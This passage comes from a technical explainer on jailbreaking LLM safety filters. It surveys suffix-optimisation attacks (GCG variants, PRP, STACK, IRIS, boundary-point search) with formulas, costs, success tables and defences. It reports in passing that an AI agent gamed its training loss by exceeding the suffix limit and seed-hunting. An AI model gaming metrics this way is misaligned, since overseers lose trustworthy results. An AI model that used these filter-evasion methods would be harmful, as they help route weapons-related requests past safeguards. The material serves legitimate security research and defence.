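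The operator can also raise the threshold. If a text needed a probability above 0.7 to pass, X would still get two texts through and Y would get none. A stricter threshold may therefore stop a string that gets every text through by a narrow margin, but it would also cause more mistaken refusals.

Probabilities are useful to the attacker because they show improvements too small to change a verdict. The attacker could count how many texts pass instead of using averages, since that is the result that matters. But most single-token swaps raise or lower a probability slightly without moving any text across the filter's threshold, so the count would rarely change and nearly all candidates would tie.

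### AI agents that design the search

An attacker who has the filter's weights can use any of GCG's descendants, and the results depend heavily on which one. *Claudini* tested them on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight filter from OpenAI. It takes a written safety policy and a message, reasons about the message in writing and then gives a verdict. The loss therefore has to cover a short sequence of tokens instead of one. This target sequence skips the reasoning and immediately gives the verdict that the message is harmless.

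*Claudini* also used AI agents to design new optimisers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 started with the code and results of 33 published methods. In each round it read the earlier results, wrote a new optimiser, ran it and checked the loss. These optimisers, not the agent itself, found the adversarial strings.

To limit the computation in each round, the agent worked with a single harmful request from ClearHarm and a budget of 10^15 arithmetic operations. The final comparison used 40 other ClearHarm requests, all about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It allowed 300 times as much computation per attack and a suffix of 30 tokens. The table shows three of the published methods and the best optimiser from each of two independent agent runs. I-GCG, a GCG variant, was the most successful of the 33 published methods.

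| Method | Loss on the training request | Loss on new requests | Success on new requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAO | 0.01 | 1.23 | 30% |
| MAC | 0.03 | 1.02 | 40% |
| I-GCG | 0.02 | 0.91 | 47.5% |
| Agent-designed, run 1 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 75% |
| Agent-designed, run 2 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 80% |

The published methods had almost no loss left on the training request but far more on new ones, a sign that their strings were overfitted to details of that one request. The gap also suggests that each method found its string once and reused it, because a method that searched again for each request should not do so much worse on new ones.

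Loss on the new requests ranks the five methods in the same order as their success rates. Loss on the training request is a poor guide. An attacker who chose the string with the lowest training loss would pick TAO's, which has the lowest success rate of the five. The optimiser from run 1 has the highest training loss but succeeded on 75% of the requests.

The agent made a similar mistake late in one run. After running out of real improvements, it lengthened the suffix beyond the limit, looked for lucky random seeds and started each search from the best earlier suffix. These tricks sharply lowered the training loss but did not help on the held-out test.

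The 80% figure is probably somewhat too high. It means 32 requests out of 40, compared with 19 for I-GCG. *Claudini* chose which optimiser to report from each run by its success on those same 40 requests, and picking the best of many optimisers this way favours lucky ones. But I-GCG had some of the same advantage, because it was the best of 33, and both runs beat it by more than 27 points, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The test also covers only the filter, without a main model behind it.

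The agent-designed optimisers contained few new ideas. The run 1 optimiser combined MAC's momentum with TAO's way of choosing candidates. The run 2 optimiser added a routine to another GCG variant for searches that get stuck. The routine changes a few tokens at random, searches briefly and keeps the result if it is better. Access to earlier work helped the agent a great deal. In a separate task, where optimisers had to make a model output random tokens, the agent's best loss was 0.12 with the full library and 2.12 when it started with only GCG and an internet connection.

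Optimisers that the agents designed on the random-token task also worked against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. The best of these optimisers made the model produce the attacker's chosen word in every test, compared with 82% of tests for the best published method after automated tuning. The agents had not used this model or any prompt-injection task during design, so their improvements are not limited to one filter. A defender who tests a filter only against published methods at their default settings is likely to overestimate how well the filter works.

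### One string for a main model and its guard

Fooling the filter gains nothing if the main model then refuses. An attacker could find one string for each and join them, but the strings can interfere with each other. In *Super Suffixes*, Adiletta, Adiletta and colleagues (2025) first searched for a primary suffix that made the main model comply, then added a secondary suffix optimised only against the guard model. The secondary suffix fooled the guard model but often weakened the primary suffix's effect on the main model.

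They therefore optimised the secondary suffix against both models at once, with a weighted sum of two losses:

*L*(*s*) = *α* *L*_main(*s*) + *γ* *L*_guard(*s*).

*L*_main is low when the main model repeats the harmful answer it gave to the primary suffix, and *L*_guard is low when the guard model classifies the whole input as benign. *α* and *γ* set the relative weight of the two terms.

This sum is hard to optimise directly because the two models divide text into different tokens, so their gradients can't be added. Adiletta and colleagues instead alternated between the models. Their program uses the main model's gradient to propose swaps for a few iterations, then the guard model's gradient for the next few. In every iteration, though, it measures both losses for each candidate and keeps the one with the lowest weighted sum. It can measure both because candidates are checked as text, which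 each model can split into its own tokens.

The guard model was Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier from Meta with 86 million parameters. The results below are for 99 requests for malicious code. The guard score is the average probability that Prompt Guard 2 gave to the label "benign".

| Main model | Refusals, no suffix | Refusals, primary suffix | Refusals, both suffixes | Guard score, primary suffix | Guard score, both suffixes |
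|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 97% | 13% | 35% | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| Vicuna 7B | 35% | 0% | 5% | 0.45 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 12% | 38% | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 86% | 19% | 42% | 0.42 | 0.93 |
| Phi-3 mini | 96% | 21% | 44% | 0.29 | 0.93 |

The second suffix raised the guard score in every case, which helped the attack get past the guard model. But even with joint optimisation, it made each main model refuse more often than with the primary suffix alone. The trade-off was worse for the attacker on HarmBench requests. Llama 3.1 refused 89% of them without a suffix, 20% with the primary suffix and 55% with both, while adding the second suffix raised the guard score from 0.23 to 0.88.

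These results show that an attacker can hide a jailbreak string from a detector of jailbreak strings. They are much weaker evidence that the same method would get a request past a filter that blocks the plain request. Meta designed Prompt Guard 2 to detect jailbreaks and prompt injections, and a plain request for malware is neither. The model gave the malicious-code requests an average score of 0.76 before anyone added a suffix. The primary suffix made the requests look suspicious, and adding the secondary suffix made them look slightly less suspicious than they had with no suffix.

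An average guard score also has the weakness of the toy example above, because it does not reveal how many requests passed. An average of 0.43 could come from scores near 0.43 or from a mixture of scores near 0 and near 1. Nor are these suffixes universal. Adiletta and colleagues ran a new search for each request and each main model, at an average cost of between $0.23 and $2.12 and a time of between 9 and 85 minutes per suffix. (They also built a detector for such strings, called DeltaGuard.)

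The same kind of sum can combine two filters. *Multi-Faceted Attack* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) optimised one part of a string with gradients from one filter and used a second filter's loss to help decide which candidates to keep. It then swapped the filters' roles for the other part. With Llama Guard and Llama Guard 2 in these roles, the strings got 100% of a set of StrongREJECT requests past Llama Guard and 95% past Llama Guard 2. Results varied widely on filters that were not used in the search. On Llama Guard 3, the success rate was 5% on the StrongREJECT requests and 100% on another collection. On OpenAI's moderation filter, whose weights are not public, the rates were 50% and 20%.

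### Search with scores alone

If the filter returns a score for each text, an attacker does not have to rely on strings built elsewhere. The attacker can run GCG with random tokens in its shortlist and leave the rest of the search unchanged.

Mangaokar and colleagues ran PRP with gradients and with random swaps. For nine combinations of a main model without refusal training and a guard model, the complete attack succeeded on an average of 88% of requests with gradients and 90% with random swaps. They concluded that the gradients added little. The comparison slightly favours random swaps, because for two of the three guard models that version tested 512 candidates per iteration and the gradient version only 256. They also judged the answers by keyword matching. Still, hiding the weights of these guard models would have protected them very little.

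The best-known attack of this kind on a commercial filter comes from *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues, 2024), which targeted text-moderation-007, a filter that OpenAI offered as a separate free service. The filter scored each text between 0 and 1 for several categories of harm and flagged every category whose score exceeded a threshold. OpenAI did not publish the thresholds, which could differ between categories, so Hayase and colleagues used the sum of all the scores as the loss and counted a success only if the filter raised no flag.

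To find a universal suffix, they averaged this loss over 20 harmful texts and tested the result on 554 others. A 20-token suffix, found in 100 iterations and 2,000 requests to the service, left 99.2% of the test texts unflagged. A five-token suffix reached 94.8%, but took 2,000 iterations and 40,000 requests. Each request carried 32 candidate texts, so the filter scored 64,000 texts in the first search and 1.28 million in the second.

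Some of this success was not due to the suffix, because the filter missed about 34% of the 574 texts without a suffix. If it missed the same proportion of the test texts, it would have flagged about 364 of them without one. Counting only those texts lowers the success rate slightly, to about 99% for the 20-token suffix, which left at most five texts flagged, and about 92% for the five-token suffix.

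Hayase and colleagues also searched for a separate suffix for each text. After scoring 320 candidates per text, they had found 20-token suffixes that got 91% of texts past OpenAI's filter and 87% past the first version of Llama Guard, a 7-billion-parameter guard model. With five-token suffixes, which give the search fewer tokens to change, the rates were 84% and 59%. None of these experiments included a main model, so they measure only how easily a text can avoid a flag.

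OpenAI has since deprecated this filter, text-moderation-007, and replaced it with omni-moderation-latest, which accepts images as well as text, according to OpenAI's guide to moderation. *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* reports a 42% improvement on an internal test in 40 languages. The 2024 success rates don't apply to the new model, but better accuracy across languages doesn't show that it resists optimised strings.

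### Search with verdicts alone

A system that reveals only whether it blocked a message is much harder to search against. Shieldstral's score for the question about hurting someone corresponds to a gap of about 4.3 between the "yes" and "no" logits. Suppose that one random token swap in 100 is helpful, that each helpful swap lowers the gap by 0.5, and that their effects add up. The attacker then needs nine helpful swaps. (Only the gap of 4.3 is real.)

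With score access, the attacker finds one helpful swap after about 100 trials, keeps it and looks for the next, so the whole search takes about 900 trials. With one-bit access, the filter still blocks the message after each of the first eight helpful swaps, just as it does after a useless one, so the attacker can't tell which swaps to keep. The attacker would have to guess all nine at once, and the chance of that is one in 10^18.

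A typical query reveals less than the name "one-bit access" suggests. A yes-or-no answer carries a full bit of information only if both answers are equally likely. If the filter blocks 999 of every 1,000 messages, a verdict carries about 0.01 bits on average, because the attacker can nearly always predict it.

Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) state in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that a search keeping the best of several candidates improves only if the candidates differ in measured quality. The gain from selection is proportional to the covariance between a candidate's quality and its chance of being kept. When the filter gives every candidate the same verdict, that covariance is zero and the search drifts at random.

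Davies and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, got around this problem with an automated search that uses only the filter's verdicts but can still detect small improvements and build on them. They published the general idea but withheld the code, many details of the method, and the strings that worked on deployed systems.

They first tested the search on a simple filter made by prompting GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model. Three runs each found a working prefix after about 25,000 to 30,000 queries, while random prefixes never came close to working. The search used a single harmful question, but as it went on, its best prefix also worked on more and more HarmBench questions it had not used.

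They then attacked two filters against biological misuse that were in use in November 2025: the version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers that guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, and OpenAI's input filter for GPT-5. In both cases they optimised a prefix, tried it on new questions, and scored each answer by how much of the required technical detail it contained. These scores are therefore not attack success rates.

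Without the attack, the average score on both systems was 0%. Against Anthropic's system, the prefix raised the average to 25.5%, or 39.9% counting only the best of 50 attempts at each question. Simple follow-up techniques, such as asking again, raised these figures to 68% and 80.4%. Against OpenAI's filter, the average was 75.6%, and the best of 50 attempts averaged 94.3%. The plain averages leave out empty responses, so they overstate how well a typical single attempt did. The two systems were also tested on different questions, and the scores do not show which filter is stronger.

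The search against Anthropic's system took 660,000 queries and cost $330, or about 50 cents per thousand. The search against OpenAI's filter took 800,000 queries and cost $210, or about 26 cents per thousand. Each needed more than 20 times as many queries as the test on GPT-4.1-nano. These costs exclude the months of research behind the method, which someone copying a finished program would not have to repeat. According to Davies and colleagues, experienced engineers who tried to rebuild it from the public paper still had substantial work to do.

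For an ordinary attacker, the main obstacle was probably detection rather than money. The searches set off a very large number of flags, and the researchers used accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. On a standard account, repeated flags would probably have led to a ban before the search finished, and monitoring across many queries could also detect the pattern. An attacker would have to spread the queries over many accounts or otherwise avoid detection, and the researchers did not test how difficult that would be.

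The attack was also only partly automated. The search dealt only with the filters, and Davies and colleagues used a jailbreak found by people to stop the main models from refusing. They describe such jailbreaks as routine, so this may not be much of a barrier, but the quoted costs do not include finding one. They also did not test filters whose verdicts vary strongly from one query to the next. That variation would make small improvements harder to measure.

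Anthropic confirmed that this was the first fully automated attack it knew of to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers without access to scores or weights. It also confirmed that the attack would have met the standard for a universal jailbreak in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. OpenAI knew of no earlier automated attack that had beaten its GPT-5 input filter without starting from a human-made jailbreak. Davies and colleagues told both companies about the attack at least six weeks before publication. Both reproduced it and began work on countermeasures, so the reported results apply to the filters as they were in November 2025.

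## How an attack reaches the output filter through the model's answer

An adversarial string can fool an output filter only if it is in the text the filter reads, which is the main model's answer. The attacker writes only the request, so they have to get the main model to include the string in its answer.

Mangaokar and colleagues explain why running GCG on the whole system doesn't work. GCG would need gradients that estimate how each token in the request affects the output filter's score. But the filter scores a complete answer, which the main model writes one token at a time, and at each step the program has to pick one token from the model's probabilities. Suppose that it always picks the most probable token, that the leading token has a probability of 0.50, and that a small change to the request raises a rival from 0.30 to 0.31. The program still picks the same token, so the answer and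 the filter's score don't change, and the gradient is zero. A larger change may put the rival ahead, which can change the rest of the answer and make the score jump, but the gradient can't be used to predict such jumps.

GCG avoids this problem when it attacks only the main model, because the attacker fixes the target tokens in advance and the program only measures their probability. With an output filter, nobody knows the answer until the model has written it.

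### A string that the main model repeats

PRP splits the attack into two parts that an attacker can solve separately. The attacker uses the filter's verdict to search for a string that makes the filter pass harmful text, then makes the main model begin its answer with that string.

Let *m* be the main model and *g* the output filter, with *g* = 1 for "harmful" and *g* = 0 for "harmless". A dot joins two texts. The string *d* disarms the filter if

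*g*(*d* · *r*) = 0 for every text *r*.

A second text, *c*, carries *d* into the answer if

*m*(*c* · *q*) = *d* · *m*(*q*) for every request *q*.

If both conditions hold, then *g*(*m*(*c* · *q*)) = *g*(*d* · *m*(*q*)) = 0, and the user receives the string *d* followed by the answer to *q*. The proof assumes that *q* already gets a harmful answer from the main model, so the attacker still needs an ordinary jailbreak to produce that answer.

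Both conditions are ideals, because no search can guarantee a result for every possible text. For the second condition, Mangaokar and colleagues relied on language models' tendency to continue a pattern. They put up to ten harmless questions and answers before the request and began each of these answers with the string, so that the model would probably begin its next answer the same way. An attacker can build this text without access to the main model.

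The two conditions also conflict, because a longer string fools the filter more often but the main model is less likely to copy it without a mistake. In tests with strings of 5 to 80 tokens, about 15 to 20 tokens gave the best balance.

In the best-known results, the filter was GPT-3.5, a commercial OpenAI model, which the researchers asked whether a text contained harmful content. They had no access to its weights or scores, so they optimised the string on four smaller open models and hoped it would transfer to GPT-3.5. The table shows success rates for PAP rewordings.

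| Main model | No filter | GPT-3.5 filter | GPT-3.5 filter, with PRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B | 66% | 0% | 80% |
| Vicuna-33B | 88% | 12% | 88% |
| Guanaco-13B | 84% | 4% | 84% |

The attack in the first row reached 80% without being optimised against either Llama 2-70B or GPT-3.5. But that is 14 points higher than the rate with no filter, and fooling a filter can't make an attack work better than having no filter. Mangaokar and colleagues suggest that the sample questions and answers themselves make the main model more willing to comply. Their comparison lacks a control with the same samples but without the string, which would have shown how much of the 80% came from fooling the filter. They also judged the answers by keyword matching, which overstates success rates. The large rise from 0% still shows that the filter stopped working, but the filter was a general-purpose model from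 early 2024 with a one-sentence instruction, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

PRP also isn't designed to get past an input filter. Such a filter would read PRP's whole message, which contains a harmful request and several copies of a strange string, and McKenzie and colleagues expect that it could easily block the message. It might not, because a string that stops a guard model from flagging an answer when placed at the start might also work on a copy of that model that reads the request, but PRP's search doesn't optimise the string for this.

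### Attacking the components in turn

STACK, short for "staged attack", is designed to get past both filters and the main model with one message. McKenzie and colleagues developed it at FAR.AI with the UK AI Security Institute. The message combines a string for the input filter, a PAP rewording of the request for the main model, and an instruction for the main model to repeat a second string, which is meant for the output filter.

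They tested the attack on a system built from open models, with Alibaba's Qwen3-14B as the main model. For both filters they used Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter chat model from Google, with written instructions and a few worked examples. As with Shieldstral, the score comes from the logits for "yes" and "no". To set the thresholds, they ran 4,000 harmless requests through the system and looked for a pair that together blocked just under 15% of them, with the blocks split as evenly as possible between the two filters. These filters were the strongest they tried. PAP alone succeeded on 99% of ClearHarm requests without filters and on none with them.

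In the main experiment, the attacker sees whether the system blocked a message and which component blocked it, but no scores. The attack works through the components in order, starting with the input filter, because the attacker learns nothing about the later components when the input filter blocks a message.

1. Reword the requests with PAP. This step needs no feedback from the system.
2. Search for one string that gets many reworded requests past the input filter.
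3. Keep that string and search for a second one that gets the answers past the output filter.

In the second step, the program tries each candidate string on 16 requests and counts how many the filter lets through. Each verdict is only one bit, but the count can take 17 values, so a string that works on three requests scores higher than one that works on two. This helps only if a few requests get through early in the search. The researchers used StrongREJECT requests for the search, and PAP alone had succeeded on 12% of those against the same filters, so the program probably had some successes to build on.

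They also put random tokens where the second string would later go, because the first string might otherwise have stopped working once they added the second.

In the third step, every trial runs through the whole system. The main model repeats the candidate string and answers the request, and the output filter classifies the result. A candidate also fails if it causes the input filter to block the message. The search uses only the filters' decisions, so it needs no gradient, but the main model has to write answers for every candidate. Searches against the output filter therefore took most of the computation. The 20 searches against the input filter used 71 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, and the 60 against the output filter used 436. The total of 507 GPU-hours cost about $1,000, not counting earlier experiments to find good settings.

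McKenzie and colleagues then tested four combinations of strings on ClearHarm. The best succeeded on 71% of requests, compared with 0% for PAP alone. Success rates varied considerably among the four combinations, although each string had worked well against its own filter. Because 71% is the best of four results on the same test requests, those strings would probably do a little worse on new ones. With other main models and with StrongREJECT requests, the attack still succeeded more than 30% of the time in the worst case.

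Each request had 40 rewordings, and the attack counted as successful if any one of them worked. A success rate of 71% over 40 attempts is possible even if the average attempt works only about 3% of the time. An attacker who needs one answer may not mind the failed attempts, but they produce many blocked messages that a provider could notice.

### One request, score by score

McKenzie and colleagues published the filter scores for one request about chemical weapons. The table shows how the scores changed as parts of the attack were added. A filter blocks any text whose score reaches the threshold in the last row.

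| Version of the request | Input filter's score | Output filter's score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.0000 | 0.0007 |
| PAP rewording | 0.9998 | 0.9964 |
| Complete STACK message | 0.0141 | 0.0019 |
| Threshold | 0.0474 | 0.0110 |

The input filter rates the plain request as certain to be harmful. The main model also refuses it, so the output filter gives the response a low score. The PAP rewording gets the main model to answer, but it hardly changes the input filter's score, and the output filter now has a harmful answer to flag. Adding the two strings brings both scores below their thresholds, so the user receives the answer.

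The changes look larger when expressed as gaps between the "yes" and "no" logits. For the input filter, the gap fell from about 8.5 to −4.3, below the threshold of −3.0. For the output filter, it fell from about 5.6 to −6.2, below the threshold of −4.5. At an ordinary threshold of 0.5, any gap below zero would have been enough to pass the filter. The strict thresholds, which block 15% of harmless requests, made the attack harder but did not prevent it.

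The second string may not have caused the whole fall in the output filter's score. The main model wrote a new answer to the STACK message, and that answer could have been less openly harmful than its answer to the PAP rewording.

### What the strings do to the answer

The strings are aimed at the filters, but the main model reads them too. It has to process an odd sequence of tokens, copy another one and then return to the question, and sometimes its answer is less helpful or drifts off the subject. McKenzie and colleagues measured this interference by sending the STACK messages to Qwen3-14B without any filters. Even the best combination's success rate was clearly below PAP's 99% and only slightly higher than with the filters in place. So the filters stopped few of these attacks, and most of the drop from 99% to 71% came from the strings interfering with the model's answer.

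An improved attack might recover some of that loss. The searches treated each component almost separately, requiring only that an output string not set off the input filter. McKenzie and colleagues suggest adding a term to the loss function that preserves the success of earlier stages. The joint suffix search by Adiletta and colleagues did something similar for one main model and one guard model, but the guard-fooling suffix still brought back some refusals, so the interference may be hard to remove completely.

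The strings can also interfere with the evaluation, because the judge is a language model and a string that makes one model classify harmful text as harmless might do the same to another. The researchers therefore removed the repeated string from each answer before the judge scored it.

### An attack prepared on a substitute

If all refusals look the same, the attacker can't attack the system's components in order from front to back. McKenzie and colleagues tested an alternative in which the attacker builds a substitute system, finds strings that work on it and uses them on the real target. Their substitute filters were Qwen3 models with a short instruction and no worked examples, while the target kept its Gemma 2 filters, which had longer instructions.

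On the substitute, the attacker can see the filters' scores and test the output filter directly on stored harmful answers, without having a main model generate new ones. Ten searches per filter took 5 GPU-hours for one filter and 10 for the other, and cost about $30 in total. Combined with 40 PAP rewordings per request, the resulting strings succeeded on 33% of ClearHarm requests.

| | Front to back | By transfer |
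|---|---|---|
| What the attacker learns from the target | Which component blocked each message | Nothing during the search |
| GPU-hours for the search | 507 | 15 |
| Success on ClearHarm | 71% | 33% |

The transfer attack also draws less attention because it sends the target only the 40 rewordings of each request, while the front-to-back search has to send a long series of harmful requests.

To save time, the researchers chose the strings behind the 33% result by testing which ones worked on the individual target filters. An attacker facing identical refusals couldn't do this and would have to try pairs of strings on the complete system. With ten strings for each filter, there are 100 possible pairs, so this is feasible but would take more queries, and the attacker might end up with a worse pair.

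### Filters that read the answer as it streams

The Gemma 2 output filter read only finished answers. Streaming filters, which score an answer while the model is still writing it, change which attack strings can work.

Suppose that a streaming filter gives a score *s*ₜ after each token *t* and stops the answer when a score reaches the threshold *u*. The user sees the whole answer only if

max(*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*_T) < *u*.

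When a filter scores the answer as the model writes it, a suffix at the end can lower only the scores that come after it. If the harmful instructions push the score over the threshold at token 60, in practice the filter stops the answer before the model can write a suffix at token 300. A filter that waits for the complete answer computes a single score, which the suffix can still change.

*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a current example, an open output filter of the same name with 0.8 billion parameters. The filter flags an answer if one token scores at least 0.975 or two tokens in a row each score at least 0.70, and no later token can reverse the verdict. But many open guard models still read only complete answers, including Llama Guard and Shieldstral according to Lenin and colleagues, so suffixes remain a threat to systems that use these models.

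PRP and the front-to-back version of STACK both place their string at the start of the answer, where it could still work against a streaming filter. This is harder than getting past a filter that reads the finished answer, because the string has to keep every score below the threshold until the answer ends. The transfer version of STACK used a suffix because McKenzie and colleagues could not find a prefix for the output filter that transferred well. They conclude that this version would fail against a streaming filter. They tested their strings only on filters that read finished answers. In a separate staged attack, they got past the filters of Claude Opus 4, a commercial Anthropic model whose output filter can stop an answer midway, but they used no adversarial string against that filter.

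When a model streams its answer, the user has already seen the beginning by the time the filter stops it, and an attacker may be able to piece together much of the answer from several such fragments. *SentGuard* (2026) reduces this leak by holding back each group of sentences until a filter has checked it. In its tests, the filter caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within the first two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe ones.

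An unfinished answer is also harder to judge than a complete one, because the same opening words may lead to a refusal, a textbook summary or a recipe. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), a token-by-token filter scored about two points lower on average than the version that reads complete texts. Lenin and colleagues have since reached an F1 of 83.6% with a streaming filter, about the same as the best full-answer filters in their comparison.

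They also found that nearly 98% of the harmful answers in their first training dataset were harmful from the first token, so a filter could do well in training by judging the user's request and ignoring the answer. When they tested the filter trained on this data with pairs of answers to the same request, one safe and one harmful, it classified both correctly in only 13.9% of pairs. An output filter that judges only the request would add little protection, because a request that gets past the input filter would probably get past the output filter too. They then trained the filter further on examples in which about half of the harmful answers begin safely.

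Hiding the request from the output filter, as McKenzie and colleagues did, keeps one string in the request from fooling both filters. However, it also helps an attacker who asks the main model to disguise its answer, for example by replacing the names of chemicals with harmless words. For this reason, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the input and output filters in Anthropic's earlier system with an exchange filter, which reads the request first and then the answer as the model writes it. Human testers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 queries to the new design, compared with 13 in 695,000 queries to the old one. That is about half the rate, although two cases are too few for a precise estimate. Hiding the request could still be the better choice against optimised strings.

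### Hiding what the attacker needs

McKenzie and colleagues recommend three changes, each removing something STACK depends on. They have not tested how much protection the changes give.

The first defence is to hide which component blocked a message, because the front-to-back search depends on knowing this. A fixed refusal from the filter would reveal it, so they suggest that the main model write the filter's refusals too.

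Response times can reveal the same information, so the second change is to run every message through every component, even after one has flagged it. The provider then pays to generate answers that nobody will see, but the extra cost should be modest on ordinary traffic, because the filters block few messages and the rest pass through every component anyway.

Streaming makes both changes less effective. If an answer breaks off halfway, the user can see that the message passed the input filter and that the main model did not refuse. To hide this, a provider would have to hold back the text until the output filter had finished, and would lose the speed that streaming provides.

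The third change addresses transfer, which works even when all refusals look identical. An attacker needs a substitute that resembles the real filter, so providers should not release the weights of the filter or a closely related model, or offer either as a separate moderation service. They can also make the filter less like public models by fine-tuning it on private data or by starting from a base model that nobody else has. It is unclear how different the filter has to be. STACK's strings transferred from Qwen3 to Gemma 2, which come from different companies, so keeping the exact filter secret may not be enough.

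McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) point out in *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* that their test system differs from commercial ones. Its models were probably much smaller, its filters lacked the large-scale synthetic training that Anthropic used, and all the requests were in English. These differences probably make commercial filters harder to beat. However, the strict thresholds in the test favoured the defender.

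## Why one string works on many requests and sometimes on other models

A string is universal if it works on requests the attacker did not use in the search, and it transfers if it works on a model the attacker did not use. Both ideas come from research on images. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues found a single faint pattern that made a classifier mislabel most natural images, and such patterns also worked well on other classifiers. Studies of language models often test universality and transfer together, but either can occur without the other. For example, a string may work on hundreds of requests to one model and on none to another.

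### One request is often enough

The usual way to make a string universal is to minimise the summed loss over many requests. Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, found that this is often unnecessary. They ran GCG separately on each of 50 harmful requests, then tested each resulting suffix on all 50. On Llama 2, suffixes succeeded on the request they were made for 34% of the time, while the best single suffix succeeded on 88% of the 50 requests. On Llama 3, the rates were 2% and 18%.

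On all five open models in the experiment, even the average suffix worked more often across the 50 requests than suffixes did on the requests they were made for. An attacker with one request would therefore have had better odds using a suffix made for a different one. Most of the searches must have ended far from the best possible suffix for their own request, because no other suffix could have beaten that one.

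Suffixes differ partly by chance. When Huang and colleagues repeated the searches with ten random seeds, the same request produced suffixes of very different strength, but some requests reliably produced better suffixes than others. Sometimes the best suffix had failed on the request it was made for, so an attacker who discards failed suffixes may throw away the most useful one.

Only a minority of suffixes work on a large share of requests. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) made 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2-2B, a small open model, using one request for each. They then tested the suffixes on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on between 20% and 60%.

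### Attention hijacking

*Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) gives an early geometric explanation. It reports that, in a model's internal representation, a gibberish string can lie close to the text it was optimised to produce. The model may then process the gibberish as if it were meaningful text.

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif looked instead at attention, the mechanism that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. The software inserts a few fixed tokens between the user's message and the answer to mark where the answer begins. When the researchers blocked attention from the suffix to these tokens in 1,000 successful jailbreaks, nearly all the jailbreaks failed. Blocking attention from the suffix to other parts of the text stopped only some of them.

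The suffix does more than make the model begin with "Sure". Even when the researchers themselves wrote a compliant opening for the model, blocking the same connection stopped most of the jailbreaks. They also copied the attention output at the fixed tokens from a successful attack into a failed attack on the same request, and in most cases the failed attack then succeeded.

To measure how much the suffix contributes, they defined a dominance score. Let *Y* be the total attention output at the last token before the answer, and *Y*ₛ the part that comes from the suffix. Both are lists of numbers, and the score is

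*D* = (*Y*ₛ · *Y*) / (*Y* · *Y*).

The scores of all the tokens add up to 1. Suppose the total is (3, 4), and that the suffix contributes (3, 3) and the request (0, 1). The suffix then scores 21/25, or 0.84, and the request 4/25, or 0.16. (A real model uses thousands of numbers, not two.)

GCG suffixes scored about 1.5 times as high as other kinds of added text, including handwritten jailbreaks, and the harmful request contributed almost nothing in many layers. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this hijacking. The model can still answer the request, presumably because the answer's tokens draw directly on the request.

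Suffixes that hijack more strongly also tend to be more universal. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between hijacking strength and universality was 0.55 in the layer where it was highest, which leaves most of the variation between suffixes unexplained. The pattern remained when the researchers looked only at attempts the model had refused, so it isn't just a by-product of success.

The researchers used two interventions to test whether hijacking causes universality. First, they added a term to GCG's loss that rewards attention from the fixed tokens to the suffix. Second, they weakened the strongest 1% of connections from the user's message to those tokens while the model was running.

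| Model | Average universality, plain GCG | With attention term | Attack success, normal model | With connections weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B | 11.2% | 20.9% | 60.0% | 9.3% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 2.1% | 9.5% | 60.0% | 23.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35.1% | 38.6% | 60.0% | 16.3% |

Both interventions changed attack success in the predicted direction, and the second lowered scores on ordinary benchmarks by at most 2.2 percentage points. This is good evidence that hijacking matters for GCG suffixes. It is weaker evidence for a defence, because the test used suffixes found on the unmodified models, and an adaptive attack might find others. The benefit to the attacker also varies, since an attention term gave mixed results in Ben-Tov and Sharif's toolkit experiments.

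### The refusal direction and IRIS

Huang and colleagues suspected that universal suffixes switch off refusal in general, rather than just making one opening to the reply more likely. Many models represent refusal largely along one direction in their internal state. Researchers can find this direction by averaging the internal state over harmful requests and subtracting the average over harmless ones. Removing the component along this direction while the model runs can disable refusals. On Llama 3, this produced harmful answers to 94% of requests without any suffix.

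IRIS, the attack that Huang and colleagues built on this idea, adds a penalty to GCG's loss:

*L*(*s*) = −(1 − *β*) log *p*(*t* | *x*, *s*) + *β* Σ (*r* · *h*)².

The first term is the usual one, for the probability of the target *t* given the request *x* and the suffix *s*. In the second term, *r* is the refusal direction, *h* is the internal state at the last input token, and the sum runs over the model's layers. This penalty is zero when the internal state has no component along the refusal direction. *β* sets the balance between the two terms. IRIS also replaces the standard target with the answer the model gives when its refusals are disabled.

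Plain GCG, with a separate suffix for each request, succeeded on 2% of requests to Llama 3. Adding the penalty raised the rate to 50%, and changing the target as well raised it to 58%, so most of the gain came from the penalty. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's experiments, the new target helped more than the penalty, so which change matters more seems to depend on the model.

Suppressing refusal doesn't necessarily hide the attack. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) notes that a detector reading the model's internal activations may still flag suffixes optimised only against the refusal direction.

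The next table shows how well single suffixes found on Llama 3 worked against OpenAI's commercial models on 50 requests not used in the search. AutoDAN is a genetic algorithm that improves a handwritten jailbreak through repeated variation and selection.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| GCG with IRIS | 86% | 30% | 22% | 22% |
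| AutoDAN | 72% | 14% | 56% | 60% |
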